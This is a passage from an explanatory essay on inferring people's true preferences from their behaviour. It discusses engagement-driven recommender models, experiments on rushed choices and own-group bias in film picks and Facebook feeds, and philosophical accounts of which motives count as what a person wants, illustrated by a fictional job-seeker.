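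Looking at individual sessions instead of the average would help in this example. Single-item sessions would make up 10% of the total in the second row but about 17% in the last. This doesn't help in general, because p and q affect the distribution of session lengths in exactly the same way. If items are worth 4 each, with q at 0.8 and p at 0.5, utility is 14. Swapping the values of p and q cuts utility to 2, but every session length is just as common as before and the average is still 6. The platform can observe only the total of wanted and unwanted viewing, just as the observer could learn only the sum of the value of crisps and the pull of the bag.

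A well-meaning outsider would face the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plug-in that reorders a feed on the user's behalf. If the plug-in learns only from what the user does, it too will favour whatever keeps them on the feed.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that produces the longest sessions is not the best for users, it must be more moreish than the best content, have a longer span but a lower value, or both. The second case can happen without any automatic behaviour. Someone who wants to mend a tap might need only one short video, but would watch a whole series if the instructions were spread over it. Suppose there is no automatic behaviour (p = 0) and W = 1. Content with a value of 2 and a span of 0.8 then gives sessions of 5 items and a utility of 5, while content with a value of 1.4 and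 a span of 0.9 gives sessions of 10 items and a utility of 4. A platform that chooses content by session length can therefore pick the worse option even when users act entirely deliberately.

On the other hand, if none of a platform's content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing content to maximise session length serves users almost as well as possible. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

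Much real content is probably somewhere between crisps and salad, because things that grip System 1 are often also enjoyable. In one of their examples, each item's value is 2 + p, so it rises as the item becomes more moreish. With W at 1 and q at 0.8, utility rises from 5 when p is 0 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and sessions average about 6.2 items. Utility then falls as sessions keep lengthening, and reaches zero at about 14.5 items. Longer sessions therefore go with higher utility only up to a point, and a platform that removed everything tempting would make its users worse off.

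Utility also depends on the mixture of items. A feed that draws at random from several sources behaves like one source with their average p, q and v. If half the items have a moreishness of 0.8 and half have none, and the other numbers are as in the table, utility is 4.3, well above 3, the average utility of the two separate feeds. The less moreish items interrupt the runs of automatic watching and give the user a chance to use System 2 and leave.

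Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to anyone's behaviour, so these results are theoretical. They assume that the supply of content does not change during a session and that users can accurately predict what a visit is worth. They also tried a version in which interest fades gradually instead of ending all at once, and it behaves in much the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people spend time online that they don't value. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being and afterwards used Facebook 22% less than before. Morewedge and colleagues take this to mean that part of the users' earlier activity was habitual. That is plausible, though the users may also have learned during the four weeks that they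 liked the alternatives more than they had expected.

### Choosing films in a hurry

If people choose differently when they choose automatically, a system trained on their automatic choices should learn something different about them. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this by studying prejudice. They expected people to favour members of their own group more when choosing quickly, and algorithms to learn the difference. They measured favouritism from choices, so their results do not depend on whether tests of implicit attitudes predict behaviour.

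In their first experiment, 981 people in the United States picked four films from a list of 42, which appeared three at a time. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, such as "Amanda A.", chosen to suggest a particular race and gender. A recommender counted as own-group if the name matched the participant's race or gender. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the quality of the films could not explain any general preference for own-group recommendations.

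The researchers told about half the participants that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. The rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the unhurried ones 5.7. Everyone received a link to watch one of the films they had picked, so their choices had a small real consequence.

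The second experiment repeated the task with 753 white men, which made it easier to define each participant's own group. The table gives the paper's regression results. The last column shows how many places higher own-group films came in the rankings an algorithm learned from each set of choices.

| Experiment | Condition | Extra chance of choosing an own-group film | Extra places in the learned ranking |
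|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unhurried | 0.9 points (not significant) | 1.0 |
| 1 | Rushed | 3.0 points (p < 0.01) | 2.7 |
| 1 | Rushed minus unhurried | 2.1 points (p < 0.05) | 1.7 (p < 0.01) |
| 2 | Unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 |
| 2 | Rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 |
| 2 | Rushed minus unhurried | −0.3 points (not significant) | 1.4 (p < 0.05) |

In the first experiment, haste seems to have made people favour their own group more. On a scale where eating crisps 70% of the time scores 0.85, the preference for an own-group name was about 0.20 among rushed participants and 0.06 among unhurried ones. The second experiment found only a small difference, in the opposite direction.

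The paper's text and tables do not always agree. For the first experiment, the text gives unhurried participants' preference as 1.4 points and marginally significant (p < 0.10), but the table gives it as 0.9 points and not significant. An appendix lists 992 participants instead of 981. For the second experiment, the text gives rushed participants' preference as 12% of the rate for other films, but half a point on a base of nearly 13% is only about 4%. The first discrepancy matters most because Agan and colleagues argue that names affected only the rushed participants, which the table supports better than the text.

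Two experiments with different results need not contradict each other, since each estimate is uncertain. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimate that rushing raises own-group favouritism by about 1.1 points (standard error about 0.8), which is not statistically significant. The effect may be real, but the evidence for it comes from the first experiment.

Participants in that experiment may also have used the names deliberately, as a clue to which films they would like. Agan and colleagues note that tastes in film differ by race and gender in the United States. A participant might reasonably expect someone like them to recommend films they would enjoy. Agan and colleagues reply that if names were useful for this, they should have affected the unhurried participants as well. But unhurried participants had time to read the reviews, so they would have needed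 the names less than someone with only five minutes. The experiment shows that people chose differently under time pressure, but it doesn't show that they would have disowned the reason for their choices.

The National Bureau of Economic Research still lists the study by Agan and colleagues as a working paper from 2023. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a trial registration, describes a larger version of the film task, in which 1,600 white men each choose five films. The registration was last updated in July 2025 and contains no results. The new experiment was designed to detect a difference between conditions of at least 2.1 points, the same size as the effect in the first experiment. If the true difference is closer to 1.1 points, the new experiment would miss it about two times in three, by the usual standards for such calculations.

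### From a person's choice to an algorithm's ranking

To produce the rankings, Agan and colleagues trained one algorithm on the choices of 70% of the rushed participants and another on those of 70% of the unhurried ones. Both were random forests, which predict an outcome by combining many decision trees. Their inputs included the participant's age and favourite genre, the film's rating, and the race and gender suggested by the recommender's name. Both algorithms then ranked films for the same remaining participants.

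In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured own-group films more. This is surprising in the second experiment, because the rushed participants had shown no more favouritism than the others. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm replaces individual choices with averages over similar cases, which removes much of the random variation and makes a small bias easier to detect. In a simulation with a small real difference between two groups, the average p-value in samples of 1,000 clicks was 0.030 for the clicks and 0.002 for an algorithm's predictions.

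But averaging also preserves differences that arose by chance. If the real difference between the groups is removed from the same simulation, the clicks in any one sample will still differ a little, and the algorithm will build that difference into its predictions. The predictions vary so little otherwise that the difference would be significant on a standard test in about 70% of samples. The rankings in the second experiment did favour own-group films, and anyone using such a system would see fewer recommendations from people outside their group. But the rankings are much weaker evidence that rushed choosers were more biased, since another few hundred participants might have produced a different gap.

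Pooling data can also spread a bias between people. If a fifth of users tend to skip recommendations from another group, a system that averages over all users will rank those recommendations lower for everyone else too.

A third experiment tested whether the algorithm's order affected people's choices. Agan and colleagues recruited 757 white men, who all chose in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order, and others saw them in an order set by the algorithm that had learned from rushed choices in the second experiment. The algorithm placed own-group films about 8.3 places higher than others, about as much as it raised films in a participant's favourite genre. With the random order, participants were 0.8 percentage points more likely to choose an own-group film than another film they had seen, which was not a significant difference. With the algorithm's order, this advantage was a significant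 3.5 points larger. If the researchers had trained a new algorithm on these choices, its training data would have shown stronger own-group favouritism, part of which the old algorithm had created.

### A choice formula that can reverse the bias

Agan and colleagues also describe the bias mathematically. Let u be how much someone values a post, and let g be 1 for a post from another group and 0 for a post from their own. Their formula is:

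P(engage) = exp[u × (1 − b × g)] / (1 + exp[u × (1 − b × g)])

The number b is the bias, which they assume is larger when people choose quickly. The formula is meant to make people less likely to engage with posts from another group. When a post's value u is 1, a bias of 0.5 lowers the probability of engaging from 73% to 62%. But when u is −1, the same bias raises the probability from 27% to 38%, because multiplying u by 1 − b brings it closer to zero, which makes a negative value less negative.

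In this formula, a negative value means the person is more likely to pass over a post than to engage with it, which is normal for a feed. In the film experiments, people chose 13–19% of the films they were shown. For a film that someone would choose 18% of the time, a bias of 0.1 against the recommender's group would raise the rate to about 20%. The formula would then predict that rushed people favour other groups.

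Subtracting a fixed amount from the value of every out-group post, as in u − b × g, easily fixes the formula, because the bias then always makes engagement less likely. With b at 0.2, a film chosen 19.4% of the time when an own-group member recommends it is chosen 16.4% of the time when an out-group member does, which matches the rates for rushed participants in the first experiment. The bias then works like the pull of the open bag, with the opposite sign. The experimental results do not depend on the formula, because the researchers measured choices directly. But their general claim that learning from engagement always increases favouritism towards people's own group does not follow from the formula as they wrote it.

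### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues tested whether something similar happens on a real platform by comparing two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, many of them from people's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. They reasoned that people react to posts more automatically than they add friends, so News Feed should have learned more of their automatic biases. In a survey of 300 people, respondents described themselves as more deliberate about adding friends on all nine measures, but the overall difference was fairly small, at 0.22 standard deviations.

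In 2020, 662 Facebook users in the United States shared their screens with a research assistant on a video call. They looked at the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated each one that came from a person, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the assistant noted the poster's apparent race. 436 of them also went through 60 suggestions from People You May Know. About 200 people in India did both tasks, with religion in place of race.

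The table shows how many places higher the algorithms ranked people from the user's own group, after allowing for the user's ratings. Standard errors are in brackets. The second row reweights the American sample to match the country's population.

| Sample | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
| United States, reweighted | 1.19 (0.42) | 0.35 (0.45) |
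| India | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

All three News Feed results are significant, but none of the People You May Know results are. In the American sample, a post that a user rated one standard deviation higher appeared about 1.7 places higher, so coming from the user's own group raised a post about as much as a rating 0.7 standard deviations higher. Facebook may favour relatives, who usually belong to the user's group, so Agan and colleagues also checked whether they explained the advantage. Among posts from people outside the family, it was still 1.16 places.

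However, the theory is about the difference between the two algorithms, and a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other do not establish a difference. If we treat the estimates as independent, the gap between the algorithms is 1.4 places in the unweighted American sample, which is clearly significant. The gap is about 0.8 places after reweighting and about 1.0 in India, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. The bias in News Feed appears in both countries, but the contrast with People You May Know is well supported only in the unweighted American sample, whose users were young, mostly female and disproportionately Asian American.

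### Whether automatic behaviour explains the difference

Even where the contrast is secure, the automaticity of the behaviour the two algorithms learn from may not explain it, because they differ in many other ways. People You May Know may depend heavily on who has friends in common, in which case snap reactions would hardly affect it. News Feed may favour people whom the user often talks to, who may more often belong to the user's group. The check for relatives does not cover close friends. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how either algorithm works and that the comparison isolates automaticity less cleanly than their experiments do.

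The audit also assumes that the ratings show what people want. Someone rating posts in front of a research assistant might give a post by a friend of another race a higher score than they really thought it deserved. If so, News Feed could have found a preference that users were hiding, and Agan and colleagues would be wrong to call it a mistake. They give three replies to this objection.

Participants did not know that the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race or bias. Agan and colleagues also argue that people would have had to keep a running tally over 60 posts to make their ratings look even. This argument is less convincing, since a person could be a little generous each time.

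They also reply that if participants had polished their answers, this should have affected People You May Know too, where they found no bias. But participants there rated how familiar each suggested person was, not how much they wanted to add them. Few people would exaggerate how well they know a stranger to seem unprejudiced, so the absence of bias there is weak evidence about whether people polished their ratings of posts.

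The size of the effect is a stronger point in favour of Agan and colleagues than this last reply. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with a rise of about 0.75 places in News Feed. To account for the whole own-group advantage, people would have had to overrate posts from other groups by about one and a half points relative to posts from their own. Less overrating would be enough if the ratings are a rough measure of what people want, because random errors would then hide part of the link between preferences and rankings. Polite overrating could therefore explain part of the gap, but it would have to be substantial to explain all of it.

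Agan and colleagues also found that posts from a user's own group made up 44.7% of those the user rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten in News Feed, and 59.9% of those the user had recently reacted to or commented on. They interpret this as a double penalty, in which the algorithm shows people less from other groups and people then ignore more of it. But in another of their tables, 60.1% of all the posts by people in the study came from the user's own group. Compared with that figure, users interacted with their own group about as often as one would expect by chance. The percentages may come from different sets of posts, and until that is clear they are poor evidence for a double penalty.

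### Other feeds and chatbots

People put much more thought into some of the actions that platforms record than into others. Agan and colleagues asked 576 people about platforms including TikTok, Netflix and Amazon, and found wide differences in how carefully people said they considered each kind of action. They also cite a *New York Times* report that TikTok ranked videos by a weighted combination of predicted likes, comments and viewing time. Letting a video play takes much less thought than writing a comment, so a system using this kind of formula could learn quite different things about the same person depending on how it weights viewing time and comments.

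The setting can affect what a system infers as much as the type of action does. Morewedge and colleagues point out that workers save more for retirement when the money comes from future pay rises than when it comes from their present income. An algorithm trained on the first arrangement would infer that people like to save, and one trained on the second would infer that they don't. The researchers also say that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then watch lowbrow ones that the system recommends. The watch list and the viewing record are both behaviour, so a system learning from them would need a reason to trust one over the other.

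Anger can attract clicks in the same way. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that found X's "For You" algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest and fills people's feeds with posts that provoke it. This fits the media-use model if outrage keeps people reading after they would rather stop. But some people want to know about things that make them angry, so an angry reply alone does not show that a post was unwelcome.

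Morewedge and colleagues say that large language models such as ChatGPT also have this problem because they learn from biased human behaviour. Their example is that models give false answers that occur often in their training data. That problem comes from what people have written, and is little evidence of whether a chatbot misjudges what its users want. A closer parallel would be an assistant that learned from how long people kept talking to it. As with the tap-mender's videos, a long conversation could mean that the assistant was very useful, or that it took twenty messages to give an answer that should have taken two.

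## Which motives count as what the person wants

Nadia says she wants a quiet job. Over ten years she has taken three posts in which she could work alone, and in each she has ended up in charge, first of a committee, then of a department, then of the merger of two archives. Each time she put herself forward and explained afterwards that nobody else would do it. She leads well. According to her diary, she sleeps better and feels more cheerful when she is running things. She has now asked a careers adviser to find her something quiet.

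Nadia is a made-up case, but research on implicit motives suggests that people like her exist, whose stated goals are a poor guide to what they will enjoy. An adviser to a real person would first have to find out what moves her, but suppose Nadia's adviser already knows every cause of everything she does. He knows that she enjoys having an effect on people, although she has never noticed it, and that her wish for quiet goes back to an overbearing father, whom she dreads resembling. He can predict which posts she would accept and how she would feel in them. He still has to decide whether to send her the advertisement for an archivist or the one for a director.

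### Agreeing on the causes and disagreeing about the good

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives a formal example of the adviser's problem. Suppose economists have established that people choose by a rule with two scores, s and u. They discard every option whose u is below some threshold, and take the remaining option with the highest s. With a threshold of 4 and some invented scores, Nadia's choice looks like this:

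| Job | u | s | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archivist | 6 | 3 | Keeps it, but prefers the team leader's job |
| Team leader | 5 | 8 | Chooses it |
| Director | 1 | 9 | Discards it |

Bernheim imagines a family of economists who all accept the rule. Norman thinks u measures how good an option is for the person and s measures how strongly it attracts attention. On his reading, Nadia would be best off as an archivist, and a showier job has distracted her. Norma thinks it is the other way round, so Nadia would be best off as a director but never seriously considered it. Their daughter Felicity thinks both scores are real preferences, which people struggle to reconcile. She can't rank the three jobs, because each beats each of the others on one score. The three economists make identical predictions about what Nadia will do, but would give her different advice.

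One could object that Norman and Norma disagree only because they don't know enough about Nadia's brain. A full account of it would show whether s goes with attention or with pleasure, but that would settle their disagreement only because both already believe that pleasure matters and attention doesn't. That belief is easy to share about a rat that keeps returning to a rod that shocks it, but harder to share about Nadia, whose pleasure favours one job and whose convictions favour another. The adviser couldn't learn from any further fact about her brain whether her pleasure or her convictions should decide.

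### What the person endorses on reflection

One answer is that a motive counts if the person endorses it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wants to act on his desire to abstain, while the other is content to be an addict. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, Frankfurt argued, the craving that moves him is in an important sense not his own. The same is true of the reluctant eater of crisps. On this view Nadia wants a quiet job, because that is the wish she wants to act on.

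In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it is still a desire. Nadia's disapproval of her own ambition may be as much a product of her upbringing as the ambition is. If her disapproval needs the backing of a further desire, that desire needs backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can stop the series by committing to a desire without reservation. That does stop it, but people can commit without reservation to something they have misjudged.

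Peter Railton's version deals with misjudgement by adding information. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Likewise, a fully informed Nadia would know what her diary shows and might well want her actual self to lead. Or she might know all of it and still want to keep away from anything that could turn her into her father.

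Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives an example of how idealised preferences can mislead. If she already had all publicly available information, she might have no desire to read or learn, but that wouldn't show whether reading is in her interest now. Railton's wording avoids this problem because the informed self chooses for the uninformed one. But someone who knew everything might still have become too different from Nadia to speak for her. Thoma suggests that idealised preferences stay connected to the actual person if they come from sound reasoning that starts from that person's present interests and leaves the fundamental ones unchanged.

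Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, turn this idea into a practical target. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from John Rawls, who used it for a state in which someone's moral principles and judgements have come to fit together. They use it more loosely, for what a person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They then define a person's error:

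error = actual choice − choice at reflective equilibrium

Anyone who takes choices at face value assumes that this error is zero. Anyone who nudges people, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, assumes that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. The designers of recommender systems usually assume that errors average out. Ludwig and colleagues think that errors are often large and differ from person to person. Most people may save too little, but someone about to be evicted may be saving too much.

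Ludwig and colleagues' model for doing better is a savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which a consultant talked through each employee's finances. Of the 315 employees approached, 286 agreed to meet the consultant. Among those who did, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% arranged to raise them at their next pay rise, and 16% made no change. Ludwig and colleagues would like software to do the consultant's job. The user need not do all the thinking, as long as the choice is the one that careful thought would have produced. A choice does not become an error merely because later events turn out badly or the person's tastes change.

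It is hard to know when someone has reached reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues suggest showing a small random sample of users new information and other ways of framing the decision. Those who don't change their minds are probably close to it. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect. If Nadia has wanted a quiet job for ten years, however people put the question to her, she will pass, but so would someone who was merely stubborn.

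Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in a footnote to *The Inversion Problem*. By preferences they mean "what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously", though they accept that we "cannot ever hope to measure true preferences". They also say that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially, when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. They could reconcile the two claims by saying that a careful person would choose to rely on a well-trained automatic response, but this works only if the person can recognise, through careful thought, when to do so.

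### When thinking about reasons makes the choice worse

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested what happens when people analyse their tastes. Students tasted five strawberry jams, which experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to nearly worst. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

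This shows that listing reasons changed the ratings, but not that it made them worse. A student who likes cheap, sugary jam is not wrong just because an expert disagrees.

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson et al., 1993) came closer to measuring what people wanted. Students chose a poster to take home from a set that included reproductions of well-known paintings and some humorous posters. Of those who had first written about their reasons, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the others. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues thought that listing reasons made students give too much weight to qualities that are easy to put into words, such as why a joke is funny, and too little to those that are harder to explain, such as what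 is good about a Monet. They thought this effect wore off after the students had chosen, leaving them with posters they liked less.

Each of these experiments used only a few dozen students. Other work supports the general idea but narrows it. Wilson and two colleagues reported in 1989 that analysing reasons mainly changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating factual quantities. Dijksterhuis and van Olden reported in 2006 that people who were distracted before choosing a poster were happier with it weeks later than people who thought carefully, although other researchers have had trouble reproducing the benefits of distraction. All three studies used different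 tasks or measures from the originals, so they can't confirm the size of the effect on jam or posters.

Someone who accepts Railton's view can reply that a few minutes of listing reasons falls far short of full information. A fully informed student would know how soon the joke would stop being funny. This reply is fair, because the experiments count against the method of listing reasons but not against the ideal of full information. Still, an adviser can't consult a fully informed Nadia. He can only ask the actual Nadia to think harder, and she may then give most weight to whatever is easiest to list. The advantages of a quiet job, such as shorter hours and fewer meetings, are easier to list than the pleasure of getting a divided committee to agree, especially if she has never noticed that she feels it.

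### Motives that are a person's own without being endorsed

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from his owner, and sets off to report him. When he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he can't turn Jim in, and tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on the raft. Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness. If only the motives a person endorses are his own, then protecting Jim, the best thing Huck does, is not really his doing.

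Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that this gets Huck wrong. His time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words and it conflicts with what he has been taught about right and wrong. He deserves credit because he is responding to a good reason, and would deserve none if he had failed to turn Jim in because the men frightened him. The motive is therefore his own even though he doesn't endorse it, and it is better than the principle he failed to follow.

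Another of Arpaly's examples is closer to Nadia's situation. Emily believes she ought to finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she feels restless and sad because of things that are good reasons for someone with her aims to leave. Arpaly argues in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) that if Emily leaves on impulse and thinks herself weak for it, she may still be acting more rationally than if she had stayed. Nadia may likewise be responding to good reasons whenever she volunteers, and her explanation that nobody else would do it may be wrong.

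The unwilling addict doesn't endorse his craving either, and some people dislike their own tendency to skip posts by people of another race. If Nadia's unendorsed motive counts as what she wants, we need a reason to exclude theirs. An adviser who may overrule what people say, on the ground that he knows their deeper motives, could also justify almost anything.

Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder offer a partial reply in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) by asking how deep a motive is and how well it fits with the rest of the person. An addict's craving usually conflicts with most of what he cares about, whereas Huck's loyalty to Jim conflicts mainly with a doctrine he grew up with. Nadia has wanted to lead for ten years, and this fits with her pride in her work and her impatience with muddle. By this standard, her wish to lead is at least as much hers as the wish for quiet.

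A prejudice can also be deep and fit well with the rest of someone's character. Arpaly would then say that it really is theirs and that they are to blame for it. But her theory is about praise and blame, so an adviser who accepts it still has to decide which of a person's own motives to help satisfy.

### No rational chooser underneath

Many economists deal with inconsistent choices by treating some of them as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen if they hadn't made those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes, without justification, that each person has a perfectly rational chooser inside them whose decisions are distorted by faulty psychology.

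In one experiment, researchers gave students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. The median answer was $7.12. When other students could choose between the mug and various sums of money, their median valuation was $3.12. It seems irrational to more than double the value of a mug because you already own it, but that doesn't show which figure is wrong. Similarly, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most would be hungrier, than just after lunch, even though they would receive the snack at the same hour. Asking what workers would choose on reflection might not settle which snack they want, because they could reflect carefully both when hungry and when full and reach different answers.

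Infante and colleagues imagine a man, Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominently displayed. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes and feelings but also has perfect self-control, unlimited intelligence and all the information there is. SuperReasoner would not necessarily choose the same food regardless of how it was displayed. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula that turns these facts into a single ranking. If there isn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominently displayed, and Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit to recover.

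Identifying the inner chooser with System 2 doesn't help defend models that treat System 2's rewards as the person's true goals. Infante and colleagues point out that slow, deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic processes. It may serve mainly to support those processes in difficult cases, and if so, there is little reason to expect it to have a complete ranking of its own.

Their critics reply that one can correct someone's preferences without believing in an inner chooser. *The econ within or the econ above* discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which a woman who cares about her health goes on sugar binges and immediately regrets them. Given what else we know about her, it seems safe to say that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. The article explains this by defining her corrected preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were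 consistent, whether or not any part of her mind already holds them.

This is a good answer when most of a person's attitudes favour the same choice, and Infante and colleagues themselves accept that people who choose a needlessly expensive energy tariff have probably made a mistake. The answer is less useful to Nadia, because she could become consistent by giving up either the talk of quiet or the committees. An adviser who picks one for her is not discovering what she wanted all along. Infante and colleagues would let him impose a consistent ranking for practical purposes, provided he admits that he has constructed it.

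In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends a different aim, which is to give people opportunities and let them choose. As Thoma explains his criterion, people are better off when they gain options and lose none. By this criterion, the adviser should send Nadia both advertisements. This is sensible, but one has to be at the top of the page, and if Nadia is like Joe, she will tend to choose that one. The criterion doesn't rank the two orders, because both give her the same options.

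### Choices count unless there is evidence of a mistake

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) that we should respect people's choices, set aside those we have reason to distrust, and accept any conflict among the rest. It is hard to identify mistakes without assuming what the person wants. If we define a mistake as a choice that goes against someone's true preferences, and learn those preferences from choices that are not mistaken, the argument is circular.

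Bernheim's later definition avoids this circularity. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and would choose differently without the misunderstanding. His example is an American in London who looks left, sees nothing and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. This counts as a mistake because he thought the road was clear and he waits when he does see traffic, so we don't have to assume that he wants to live. Regret alone is not enough. Someone who opens a box of pears and wishes she had picked the apples may just have changed her mind, but if she says she thought the box held bananas, she has identified a mistake.

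The choices that remain may still conflict. Bernheim calls one option better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If someone would accept $3 for an object when asked in one way and $5 when asked in another, and neither answer rests on a misunderstanding, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. Bernheim doesn't try to narrow the range. Thoma thinks this approach withstands the criticism of the inner chooser because it doesn't need a complete hidden ranking. People can have desires about particular features of things, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat.

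Many unnoticed influences are not mistakes by this definition. The shoppers who took the right-hand stockings need not have believed anything false about them, the person on the sofa knows what is in the bag, and the reluctant eater fully understands the situation. Bernheim also doesn't assume that the patient, long-term self is right. He suggests that people may be happiest living in the moment and may think too much when they plan, and he wonders whether economists who assume the opposite are "successful workaholics" who want others to be like them.

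He makes an exception for addiction. He and Rangel argue that drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, causing the system to exaggerate the link between cue and reward, and they count this as a misunderstanding of consequences. But if Robinson and Berridge are right, an addict can crave a drug while expecting little pleasure from it. Such a person may understand the consequences well, in which case this reason for disregarding the choice would not apply.

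The method is so cautious that it often gives no answer. Read strictly, it can't rank eating crisps against not eating them for someone who eats them on 70 evenings out of 100, because that person has chosen both. If choices are always a little random, people will eventually choose almost everything, so anyone who applied the rule to real records would have to change "never" to "rarely" and decide what counts as rare. Bernheim argues that behaviour is usually coherent enough to give useful limits, and that a partial answer is better than a complete one that depends on assumptions nobody can justify.

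He is also wary of claims that people really want something they never act on. If Norman never orders salad, an economist who says Norman prefers it but is held back by habit has probably made the preference up. This objection doesn't apply to Nadia's wish for quiet, because she does act on it. She chooses quiet posts in advance but chooses leadership once she is there, much as a dieter orders kale for tomorrow and eats a doughnut today.

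Whether her request is a mistake depends on why she made it. If she expects to be happier in a quiet job, her diary suggests she has misunderstood the consequences, and the adviser could show it to her. If she then asks for the director's job, he can disregard her original request. But if she reads the diary and says she would rather be a little less happy than become like her father, she has made no mistake. Her request then deserves respect, but so does her volunteering if she understood what she was taking on. Bernheim's method can't rank the two.

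Frankfurt would say Nadia's answer settles the matter, as long as she endorsed it without reservation. Arpaly could accept that Nadia was sincere and still think she had misjudged her own reasons, as Huck did. Infante and colleagues would warn the adviser that Nadia may not have had a preference between the two jobs until he showed her the diary, and that she might have formed a different one if he had done so on another day.

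## What evidence beyond choices can add

Nadia's adviser knew everything that moved her and only had to decide which motives counted. An adviser to a real person would also have to find out what the motives are, and more evenings of the same behaviour won't reveal them. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the goal is to learn a mental state, but the data record only behaviour. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to return. The crew can turn that time into a distance only because physicists know how the temperature, pressure and saltiness of water affect the speed of sound. Inferring what people want from their behaviour likewise requires a psychological assumption about how the two are linked. Other evidence, such as how fast someone chose or what they said afterwards, requires assumptions too, but some of these are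 easier to defend.

### Putting the crisps out of sight

The enthusiast, the indifferent eater and the reluctant eater behave alike while the open bag is on the table. If moving the bag to a cupboard removes its pull and changes nothing else, only the value of eating remains in the noisy-choice formula, and the three people eat at different rates. The last column shows what happens if the effort of getting up also subtracts 0.85 from the value of eating for each of them.

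| Person | Value of eating minus value of not eating | Bag in view | Bag hidden, no extra effort | Bag hidden, effort of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Indifferent eater | 0 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Reluctant eater | −1 | 70% | 27% | 14% |

Without extra effort, the log-odds of eating from the hidden bag equal the value difference, and the fall in log-odds equals the pull. About 50 evenings would be enough to estimate the value difference with a standard error of 0.3. That is easily precise enough to tell the enthusiast from the reluctant eater, and usually to tell either from the indifferent eater.

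An observer who forgets about the effort will wrongly conclude that the enthusiast never cared for crisps, because the enthusiast now eats on half of the evenings, as an indifferent eater would if hiding the bag added no effort. The fall in log-odds is the sum of the pull and the effort, and a single comparison can't separate the two. The observer could instead leave the crisps where they were, in an opaque tin that is just as easy to open, or put the bag across the room in plain view to measure the effort separately.

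Even the evidence from the tin depends on an assumption about how seeing the bag affects the person. Someone who loves crisps may forget there are any in the house and be glad of a reminder. The observer would then mistake a useful reminder for an unwanted pull.

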